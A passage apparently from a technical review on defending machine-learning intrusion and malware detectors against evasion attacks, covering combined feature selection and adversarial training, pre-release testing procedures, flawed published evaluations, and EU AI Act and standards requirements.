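The best evidence for combining the defences comes from NewHIKARI, an improved version of a 2021 dataset of attacks on encrypted traffic. Every model had a false positive rate of 0.01% or 0.02% and, without adversarial attack, caught between 71% and 74% of malicious flows. Differences between the models under adversarial attack are therefore almost entirely due to robustness.

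| Detection rate under attack | Timing features, ordinary training | Timing features, adversarial training | Selected features, ordinary training | Selected features, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.01% | 69.5% | 5.5% | 73.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.2% | 44.7% | 51.4% | 73.7% |
| LightGBM | 0.01% | 15.6% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| EBM | 14.9% | 46.1% | 40.1% | 72.6% |

Neither defence was reliable alone. Adversarial training did much better than robust feature selection for the random forest and much worse for LightGBM, another form of boosted trees. With both defences, all four models caught almost everything under attack that they caught without it.

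The paper states that the undefended XGBoost and EBM models detected more than half of the attacked flows, but their detection rates were 0.2% and 14.9%. The claim is apparently based on their precision, the share of alarms that were correct, which stayed above 50%.

### Where the combination failed

On HIKARI21, the original version of that dataset, adversarial training made an already weak detector almost useless. XGBoost with timing features caught 23.6% of malicious flows without attack. After adversarial training it caught 0.16%, or about 18 of the 11,300 in the test set. Its accuracy stayed at 93.2% because 93.2% of the flows were benign and the model classified nearly every flow as benign.

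Even with both the selected features and adversarial training, XGBoost caught only 0.06% of attacked flows. One likely reason is that 21 of the 22 selected features again described timing or transmission rates, so the second feature set gave the model little new information. Vitorino and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may be the wrong approach when a model already does badly on ordinary traffic. They blame the complexity of newer attacks, but NewHIKARI contains more attack variations and the same models did far better on it.

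On NewCICIDS, the corrected version of CICIDS2017, the selected features made the adversarially trained random forest worse. It caught 91.4% of attacked flows, compared with 99.1% using timing features, so it missed more than nine times as many. XGBoost fell slightly, from 99.6% to 99.3%, while LightGBM improved from 86.1% to 99.5% and EBM from 95.0% to 99.1%. A feature set that helps one model can therefore weaken another, even when both are tree ensembles trained on the same flows. The researchers distrust the near-perfect scores on this dataset and suspect that the corrections removed some kinds of attack.

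Leaving out HIKARI21, where nothing worked, the combination had the highest detection rate under attack in 10 of 12 cases.

### What these experiments cannot settle

The largest gap is that Vitorino and colleagues never trained a baseline model on all 83 features. Their results show that one small feature set beat another, but not that selecting features beats using all of them.

The features were also selected purely by statistics, without considering the attacker. If the selected set is more robust, this may be partly because the simulated attacker could do less with features such as the destination port, but the researchers did not test this. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024) instead scores each feature by how far an attacker could change it in real traffic without disrupting the network or spoiling the attack, and keeps those that are hard to change. Running the four-way test with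 features chosen this way would come much closer to answering the question.

The choice of attack also favoured the defender. The models were trained on changes made by the same tool that was later used to attack them, so they may do worse against other attacks. The attack was limited to 15 rounds on the assumption that sending too many requests to a server would attract attention, but this limit doesn't apply to an intruder who practises on his own copy of the detector.

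### Other experiments that vary both

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* includes a smaller four-way test of its detector, ERDALT, with and without each of its two parts. The first layer learns combinations of features that known attacks cannot lower and drops the features it cannot use, so it works as a form of feature selection. The rest of the network is monotonic, which is a form of robust training.

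| Feature layer | Monotonic constraint | AUC | Attacked files still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

On its own, the monotonic constraint made the detector easier to evade, because attackers could lower many of the raw features. After the first layer had dealt with those features, the same constraint raised robustness by five points. This is the clearest case of one defence depending on the other, and a good reason to deal with the features first.

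Adding more defences did not always improve the results. With adversarial training added, ERDALT detected every attacked file, but its AUC fell from 93.0% to 85.5%. The last four percentage points of robustness represent eight of the 200 malicious files in the test. A random forest that used only features whose values no known attack had lowered also detected every attacked file, with an AUC of 95.2%.

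Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues also tested their random ensemble without adding noise during training. On their artificial data, this raised the attack success rate from 32% to 37%, a much smaller rise than leaving out feature selection caused. But adding random noise is a much weaker form of robust training than using simulated attacks.

A comparison by elShehaby and Matrawy seems to favour selection alone, but it leaves out the combination, an adversarially trained network with 30 features. Their undefended network with 30 features and one hidden layer let through fewer than 30% of attacks at the largest budget, while adversarially trained networks with all 123 features and four or five hidden layers let through more than half. Depth may explain some of this gap, because deeper networks were easier to attack throughout the study. The researchers also attribute part of the small network's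 strength to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients hinder the attack, so an attacker who searches without gradients might do better.

### How the two defences affect each other

Adversarial training adds examples in the regions where an attack might evade detection. Removing features shrinks those regions, which is why Bao and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Vitorino and colleagues made one copy of each of about 187,000 malicious CICIDS2017 flows, changing one feature in each copy. If the changes were spread evenly, each of the 26 selected features would change in about 7,200 copies. With all 83 features, each would change in about 2,200, so the model would train on fewer altered examples of each feature.

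Robust training also selects features to some extent. Ribeiro and Bach (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that adversarial training of a linear model can be equivalent to the lasso or to ridge regression. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that training against L∞ attacks produces sparse models. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that adversarial training similarly makes neural networks rely on fewer features while keeping, and often improving, their performance on ordinary data.

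*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used small artificial models and data with 70 features known to be fragile. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 features in every setting. In two of the settings, the ordinarily trained model had room for every feature and dropped none.

Separate feature selection can still help, because training can identify a feature as fragile only if the simulated attack changes it, so a mistake in the attack carries over into the model. There is also some theoretical support for doing both. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adding a lasso penalty to adversarial training improves a linear model when only a few features matter and the features are uncorrelated. Flow features are rarely uncorrelated, since one filler packet can change several of them.

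Robust training works better than feature selection for features with many categories. A detector may need the destination port, even though most of the thousands of possible ports are not useful. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* points out that removing those values by hand means re-encoding the feature each time. Training can shrink their weights instead.

Feature selection can also remove a feature that robust training needs. Suppose the slow attack has a value of 0.9 for both longest idle time and the gap between the server's packets, while ordinary downloads have 0.2 for both. The two features look redundant, so a statistical method might keep only idle time. If the intruder then lowers idle time to 0.2, his flow looks exactly like a download, and no choice of weights can separate the two.

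If the team keeps both features, training can give idle time a weight of 0.5 and the server gap a weight of 1.5. Ordinary downloads then total 0.4, and the original attack totals 1.8. After the intruder lowers idle time, the attack still totals 1.45, above a cut-off of 1.1. Redundant features are useful when at least one of them is hard to change. Vitorino and colleagues also warn against removing too many features, citing an earlier detector that used only four and may be sensitive to small changes.

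### Defences in layers

Much recent work instead combines defences by adding checks that run after release. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses six models and a suspicion score, which rises when the models are unsure or disagree, or when a flow is far from normal traffic. The system then estimates the type of attack and gives more weight to the models that handle that type best.

Across seven attacks, AMDS averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for an adversarially trained ensemble and 80.9% for an ordinary one. All the gain over adversarial training came from two simple attacks that add noise or a fixed shift to every feature. On the five more precise attacks, AMDS averaged about a point lower than the adversarially trained ensemble. Its accuracy on unaltered traffic was 96.3%, three points below that ensemble. Its suspicion threshold was set at a 10% false positive rate, or 100,000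 flags per million unaltered flows.

The gain disappeared on a second dataset, which had 190 features instead of 77. Olukola and Rahimi explain this with geometry. If an attacker can shift each of d features by ε, the straight-line change can reach ε√d, so the same ε allows a change 1.57 times as long with 190 features as with 77. They suggest reducing the number of features when there are more than about 150. By the same formula, cutting 83 features to 26 would shorten the longest possible change by a factor of 1.8, but this would help only against attackers who shift many features at once. AMDS did not vary its features, so the benefit of removing features remains a prediction.

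*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) trains a selector that sends each input to one of ten defences, four of them forms of adversarial training. On UNSW-NB15, SAGE's average F1 score under attack was 85.0, compared with 76.2 for the best single defence. On traffic from an industrial test network, SAGE led by only 61.4 to 59.5, and only because the single defence almost completely failed against one attack, DeepFool. Without DeepFool, the single defence would lead by 66.7 to 64.0. The paper did not vary the features, but it cites work by Holla and colleagues that pairs adversarial training with features chosen by SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

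Extra layers can also do harm. *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) combines an anomaly filter, a smoothing step and a vote among six models. Under attack, the system was 84.5% accurate, while an undefended SVM reached 86.5%. The SVM's scores are exactly what a model would get by giving every flow the more common label, so the layered system did worse than this trivial rule. The smoothing step may be partly to blame. It replaces each value with the median of that value and its two neighbours, which makes sense for pixels but not for table columns, whose order means little.

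False alarms can also accumulate. If any of three layers can raise an alarm, and each independently flags 1% of benign flows by mistake, together they flag almost 3%.

### The order of work

The experiments support the following order, though no study has tested the whole sequence:

1. Make sure the detector works on ordinary traffic. HIKARI21 shows what adversarial training can do to one that doesn't.
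2. Remove the features that an attacker can fake at little cost, but keep some overlap among those that are hard to change.
3. Train the model robustly on the remaining features, using the limits in the threat model.
4. Score the features again on the robustly trained model, change the set if necessary, and retrain.

Teams are most likely to skip the fourth step. A feature's importance and its effect on how hard evasion is both depend on the model used to measure them. An ordinary model may rely heavily on idle time and hardly use the server's gaps, and robust training may reverse this. The original ranking would then protect a feature that the new model barely uses and might leave out one that it needs.

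Repeating the full search by Zhang and colleagues with adversarial training would be very slow, so a single round of changes is more realistic. With 26 features selected from 83, the team can try removing each of the 26 and adding each of the other 57, which takes 83 robust training runs. It should compare these changes on held-out training data, and stop when the set no longer changes or the gains are too small to matter.

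The team should then train detectors on all usable features and on the selected set, each with and without robust training, and compare the four at the same false positive rate. If robust training works equally well with both sets, the team can choose whichever is easier to collect.

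## Testing the defended model before release

The team now has one detector, and someone has to try to break it. A few thousand examples are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy because it is an average. But robustness depends on the worst input an attacker can find, which random tests will probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests of that system have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

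### The test procedure

| Step | What it can reveal | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the features, model and cut-off | Whether every test is of the same detector | A second run gives different numbers |
| 2. Measure performance without attack | What the defences cost in missed attacks and false alarms | A high average hides an attack type that the detector misses |
| 3. Plot detection against growing attack budgets | How large a change the detector withstands | Detection collapses just past the training budget, or never falls |
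| 4. Attack with full and with partial knowledge | How much the defence relies on secrecy | The attacker who knows less does better |
| 5. Run an adaptive attack | Weaknesses specific to this defence | Detection falls far below the level in step 4 |
| 6. Run a realizable attack | Whether working files or traffic get through | Edits missing from the threat model succeed |
| 7. Test on later data | How fast the detector goes out of date | Detection falls or false alarms rise from month to month |

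Freezing the detector means fixing the model's weights, the software that extracts the features, and the constants that rescale them. If the team changes any of these after seeing a test result, it needs new test examples, because it has started fitting the detector to the old ones. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to publish the exact model they tested and a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. A company can keep both in its own archive.

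**Performance without attack** should include the false positive rate and a separate detection rate for each type of attack. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), only 142 of 246,283 test flows were UDP floods, which overload a machine with packets. A detector could miss all 142 and still be 99.94% accurate.

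**The budget plot**, or *security evaluation curve*, shows the detection rate at each attack budget, with the false positive rate held constant. These two detectors are invented:

| Attack budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 88% | 61% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector B | 94% | 91% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

The last figure for B, the model that looks stronger, can't be right. An attacker with no limits could copy every feature value from a benign flow that B accepts, and B would accept the copy. The simulated attack must be failing for some reason other than B's robustness. For this check, the tester has to lift the threat model's other restrictions as well as the budget, because an attacker who can only add content may never evade a monotonic detector, however much he adds.

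The team should test the model against attackers with full knowledge of it and against attackers with partial knowledge, and report the results separately. Testing with full knowledge covers the worst case, but Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) argue in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that real intruders rarely see inside an intrusion detector. Even without that access, attackers can often get feedback. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner flags them.

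Partial knowledge can also mean that the attacker knows only some of the features. McFadden and colleagues varied what the attacker knew by using three partly overlapping Android feature sets of different sizes, in a study with 379,680 attack evaluations.

Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that relies on a small secret, provided the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A fresh random number for each decision can meet both conditions, but a secret list of selected features fails the first because replacing it means retraining the model.

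The tester should count an input as a successful evasion if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks each get 20 of the same 100 malicious flows past the detector, with no overlap between the three sets of 20. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three attacks gets 60 flows through.

**The adaptive attack** needs a tester who knows the whole defence and preferably did not build it. The tester works out why existing attacks fail and uses that to design a new one. For robust feature selection, the tester checks whether one edit can shift several features that are supposedly difficult to change, or whether an attacker can disguise a conserved feature. For robust training, the tester tries kinds of change that the training attack did not include.

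**The realizable attack** repeats the test on working files or traffic. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small numerical changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument is more convincing for images than for tabular data, where a simulated attack may alter a feature that no intruder controls.

**Later data** should come from after the training period and contain a realistic share of attacks. *DRMD* (2025) trains on the first year of each Android dataset and tests on the following years, with about 10% malware throughout. *McNdroid* (2026), which spans 12 years, found that long-term changes in malware reduce detection and cause problems even for methods designed to adapt. The team should repeat the attacks on this data too. Li and colleagues note that one detector was built to keep up with new malware, but its designers had tested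 only its ordinary accuracy.

### Why many published defences failed

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017 and showed that attackers who adapted to them could evade all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which mislead the attacker's search but leave the damaging inputs in place. The researchers beat six of these completely and the seventh partly. Madry's adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

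By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed defences were running adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless beat all 13 recent defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Some of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an older defence. Others had searched for inputs that maximised the wrong quantity, so even the best input by that measure might not have fooled the model. The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

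Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the training attack cannot reliably find damaging examples, the model does not learn to resist them. This is another reason to run the four-way comparison described earlier.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated several faulty evaluations on 100 images each and corrected them. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the defences.

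| Defence | Original test | Corrected test | Main fault in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Rounding left the attack with no usable gradient |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack took 10 steps instead of 100 |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 1% | The attack ignored the compression step |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | The search stalled or got stuck among inputs that the model rejects |

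They also found a bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. The code returned the last altered input, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A similar fault affected a test on Windows malware, in which the detector still caught 26 of 100 altered files. For 12 of those 26, the attack had found an evasive version and then discarded it, so the true figure was at most about 14.

These problems have continued. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code broke a published defence called Sabre. Its designers replied that gradient-free attacks, which Carlini and colleagues recommend trying, were outside their threat model. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues still found tests that relied on unverified attack code and gave attacks unequal amounts of computation. They built AttackBench to rank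 attack implementations by how close they come to the best known result. The same mistake appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that simple changes to fixed attacks recovered substantially more private training data from defended models.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own. Its creators considered this hard but feasible for the models of the time. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so a team should include one among its testers and assume that attackers will use them too.

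### Signs of false robustness

Athalye and colleagues list the first five warning signs below. The last two come from Carlini and colleagues and from Pintor and colleagues.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Detection stays high at an unlimited budget | The attack is not working |
| A much larger budget barely helps the attacker | The search is stuck |
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | The gradient misleads the search |
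| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | The defence hides its gradient |
| Random changes evade the detector where a gradient attack fails | The gradient attack misses nearby weaknesses |
| Doubling the number of steps lets more attacks through | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack beats a simplified copy but not the full system | The attack ignores part of the defence |

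A detector that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass their whole checklist. If a sign does appear, the attack has failed, and the tester has to repair it and run it again. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how much robustness scores depend on the attack's settings.

### Are more accurate intrusion detectors less robust?

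Raj and colleagues describe a "False Champion Problem", in which the detector that is most accurate without attack is the least robust under attack. They trained three models on about 985,000 flows from a network of connected devices: a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network usually used for sequences), and a model they call a convolutional network, although its layers are fully connected. The table shows accuracy across 12 classes of traffic, with attack budgets in standard deviations per feature.

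| Model | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 49.0% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

At the smallest budget, the ranking reverses exactly, which would happen by chance one time in six with three models. The reversal disappears at 0.05, where the LSTM beats the fully connected network, and at 0.1 all three models do about equally badly. The models also differed by less than one percentage point before the attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy in general.

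The forest's accuracy collapsed, but the cause is unclear. A model that labelled every flow benign would score 26.9%, the share of benign flows in the test set, and the forest probably did something close to this. Its inputs included the time of each flow and a number derived from the flow's identifier, and the researchers split the data at random, so the forest could have learned when each attack took place. If the times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow by 14 minutes, perhaps out of the period the forest had memorised. Removing both features and repeating the test would show whether this happened.

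The accuracy figures also don't measure how many attacks were detected. A model that mistakes one kind of attack for another loses accuracy but still raises an alarm. The simulated attacker altered benign flows too, which can lower accuracy without hiding any attack. Raj and colleagues tested no defences and attacked the forest only with examples made for the fully connected network.

### Attacks transferred between models

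In a broader comparison, Alatawi tested 15 models against eight kinds of attack on a subset of 6.3 million flow records. Alatawi designed the attacks with full knowledge of one neural network, then tried the same altered flows on the other 14 models. The random forest's balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of normal flows correctly passed, fell only from 0.98 to 0.82.

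That figure understates the damage because the attacked test set mixed 205,224 altered attack flows with 230,879 unaltered ones. The approximate detection rates below separate the two groups. The false positive rates also come from the published figures and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Detection, no attack | Detection of altered flows | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
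| Neural network that the attacks targeted | 92% | 18% | 2% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% | 1% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 48% | 1% |
| Second neural network | 91% | 68% | 1% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 75% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 54% | 41% | 14% |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between balanced accuracy without attack and detection of altered flows is about +0.26. A correlation of −1 would mean that more accurate models were always less robust. With so few models, +0.26 is not clearly different from zero, so the general claim of Raj and colleagues does not hold here.

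The most accurate models may catch fewer altered flows than slightly less accurate ones. The five with the highest balanced accuracy caught between 29% and 48% of altered flows, while three with slightly lower accuracy caught between 56% and 75%. LightGBM may have caught the most partly because it flagged more traffic, but the second neural network had about the same false positive rate as the forest and caught more than twice as many altered flows.

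The ranking was reversed in Zaro's experiment, described earlier, where a random forest did far better than a convolutional network when the attacker could not change server-side and flag features. A team therefore cannot choose a model by its type or accuracy, and has to test the candidates against its own threat model.

Three of Alatawi's attacks, PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, had median success rates between 82% and 88% when transferred from a substitute model to the undefended models. Ennaji and colleagues argue that transfer often fails on network traffic because features and the relationships between them vary between networks. The disagreement may arise because Alatawi trained the substitute and the targets on the same data and edited feature values directly, while a real intruder usually has different data and can change feature values only through the packets they send.

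Alatawi's defence results also need care. The abstract gives the attacks' average success rate before the defence as 41%, the figure quoted earlier, but the main text gives 56%, which matches the detection rates above. Adversarial training of single models cut the rate to 25%, and the adversarially trained ensemble cut it to 3%. But the ensemble had trained on examples from the same eight attacks used to test it. Another model correctly identified which attack had produced an altered flow 97% of the time, so the ensemble may have learned to recognise the attack tools. An adaptive attack could have tested this, but Alatawi did not run one. The attacks also came from one of the libraries in which Pintor and colleagues found the PGD bug, though possibly from a later version.

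### How much 100 samples can show

Testers often attack only about 100 inputs because each attack takes time. When Tong and colleagues retrained one PDF detector on real attacks, it resisted attack on 96 of 100 files. Its resistance on all such files could be somewhat higher or lower than 96%. The Wilson interval estimates the likely range:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of samples, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 100, the interval is 0.943 ± 0.041, or about 90% to 98%, so the detector might miss anywhere from one attack in fifty to one in ten. If it catches 960 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 94.6% and 97.0%. If it catches all 100 out of 100, the lower limit is still about 96%.

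Small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better. Suppose detector A catches 96 of 100 attacked files and detector B catches 92 of the same files, with A catching everything that B does. The detectors disagree on only four files. If they were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same detector one time in eight.

Measuring false positive rates takes much larger samples. Ten false alarms in 1,000 benign flows give a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than one benign record in 100,000, the team would need to test about 300,000 benign records and get no false alarms.

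These intervals assume independent samples, but a hundred flows from one scanning tool may behave almost like a single sample. The intervals also cover only the attack the team ran, and a better attack could push the detection rate well below the lower limit.

### The acceptance record

The team should write down its decision so that someone who was not involved can check it and repeat the tests. The entries below are invented, for a detector that protects the hospital's booking server from the slow attack.

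| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The intruder wants to hold connections open without an alarm. He knows the features and has similar traffic, but not the weights. He controls client timing and padding. |
| Features, with reasons | Server packet gaps: he can change them only by prompting replies. Longest idle time: easy to shorten, but useful against careless attackers. Average payload removed: he can pad it freely. |
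| Training settings | Cost-aware boosted trees with a separate limit for each feature, benign flows left unaltered. Data sources, software versions, random seed and cut-off attached. |
| Results without attack | 470 of 500 attacks caught (94%, interval 92–96%). 50 false alarms in 50,000 benign flows (0.1%). |
| Attack results at the same cut-off | Partial knowledge: 430 of 500 caught (86%, interval 83–89%). Full knowledge, adaptive: 355 of 500 (71%, interval 67–75%). Real traffic on a test network: 88 of 100 (interval 80–93%). Curves, attack settings and code attached. |
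| Remaining weaknesses | An intruder who prompts frequent replies can make the server's gaps look normal. The team tested only one model of server. |
| Conditions for retesting | Any change to the features, extraction software, model or cut-off; a new server; a newly discovered edit; a false positive rate above 0.2% for a week; or six months since the last test. |
| Decision | Accepted for raising alarms, but not for blocking connections automatically. Name of the person responsible and date. |

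## What regulators and standards bodies ask for before deployment

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some AI systems to document much of what goes into an acceptance record. The Act is unusual among laws in naming evasion and poisoning attacks. Most other documents on the subject are standards, drafts or advice, which a company can ignore unless a customer or regulator insists on them.

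### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest product rules apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes some AI in medical devices and in power and water supply. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the text, lists five AI-specific threats:

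- data poisoning, which tampers with training data
- model poisoning, which tampers with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as recovering private training data from a model
- flaws in the model itself

Article 15 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these threats. It does not mention feature selection or adversarial training, so a provider could use either, both or something else, such as blocking clients that send too many probing requests.

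The article also uses "robustness" differently from most researchers in adversarial machine learning. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests remedies such as backup systems. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. For the slow-attack detector, a faulty clock that records the wrong packet gaps would be a robustness problem, while an intruder's filler packet would be a cybersecurity problem. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. They find shortcomings in the provisions and hope their analysis will help people writing standards and benchmarks.

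Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate and no attack budget, and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Other parts of the Act require evidence. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Annex IV requires a technical file with the main design choices and their reasons, the test methods, and signed and dated test reports. A team that kept the time gaps between the server's packets as a feature, because an intruder can hardly change them, could explain that choice in this file.

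Complete documentation does not prove that a system is hard to attack. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could answer yes even if the reports showed that detection failed under attack.

### Which systems the Act binds, and when

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. One consists of sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The other consists of AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU safety laws that require an outside assessment.

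Most detectors studied in research on robust features and robust training would probably fall outside both groups. Recital 55, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. An intrusion detector on a power company's network would therefore usually not count as high-risk, even if a successful attack could cut off the electricity. A model that closes a gas valve when the pressure looks dangerous probably would count as high-risk. Intrusion detectors sold as products come under a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027.

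In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Article 15 is unchanged, but it now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the dates were postponed because the necessary standards and support measures were not in place.

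The new law also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance, convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that schedules turbine maintenance to save money might therefore fall outside Article 15, unless a wrong schedule could make a turbine break apart.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption could last for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

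This could discourage providers from replacing easily faked features in an old model, because the change may require them to bring the whole system into compliance, while keeping those features does not. The article and its recital do not specify whether retraining the same design on new attacks counts as a significant change.

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they meet that law's conditions, but only for requirements that their declaration of conformity covers. Good password security and regular updates would therefore not be enough to show resistance to evasion.

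### The European standards are unfinished

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a provider can test. Companies don't have to use them, but those that do can presume their systems meet the requirements the standards cover, according to the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*. This presumption applies only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

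The standard closest to the two defences is *prEN 18282*, a draft on AI cybersecurity from CEN-CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies. They sent it out for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. It follows much the same order as the work described so far. The provider identifies the system's circumstances, weaknesses and threats, chooses measures, tests them, and documents the results. For each of the five threats in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it.

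The draft also has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. According to the introduction, the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

The CEN-CENELEC draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which suits images better than malware or network traffic. EvadeML's edits to PDFs and the filler packet in the slow attack can both make large changes to the input. The draft's separate definition of model evasion covers both attacks because it doesn't limit the size of the change. A tester who relied on the first definition might try only small changes and miss the larger ones that real attackers use.

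Under the *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage ends well. They would then address the comments in the next version. Providers would get guidance sooner, but a provider could follow the first version correctly and its system could still have a weakness that reviewers had already pointed out.

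Work on robustness in the Act's narrower sense is further behind. The Serbian standards body's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) records that a draft covering both accuracy and robustness was open for comment until January 2026. Standards bodies appear to have split the draft since then. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project record, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate robustness standard, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg, shows that a quality management standard was out by July 2026. Providers can therefore get detailed instructions for organising their work before there is an agreed way to measure robustness.

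### NIST, ISO/IEC and ETSI

The 2025 terminology report by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST gives regulators and companies a common vocabulary, but it is not binding. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that predict or classify, the goals are to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information.

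Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about defences than many researchers who propose them. They single out three classes of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Models that use any of the three lose some accuracy in exchange for robustness and need extra computation. In their view, building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate remains an open problem. Feature selection is not one of the three, so a company that relied on it alone would get little support from their report.

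The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks, not how to improve it. Part 1, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists as published in 2021, gives an overview. Part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods that can prove a property, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Interval bounds are a simple example. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of inputs.

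Statistical tests can miss rare failures, and a proof holds only within its perturbation budget. The series also doesn't cover decision trees, which many detectors for tabular data use. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a proposal for a fifth part on applying the methods to other kinds of model.

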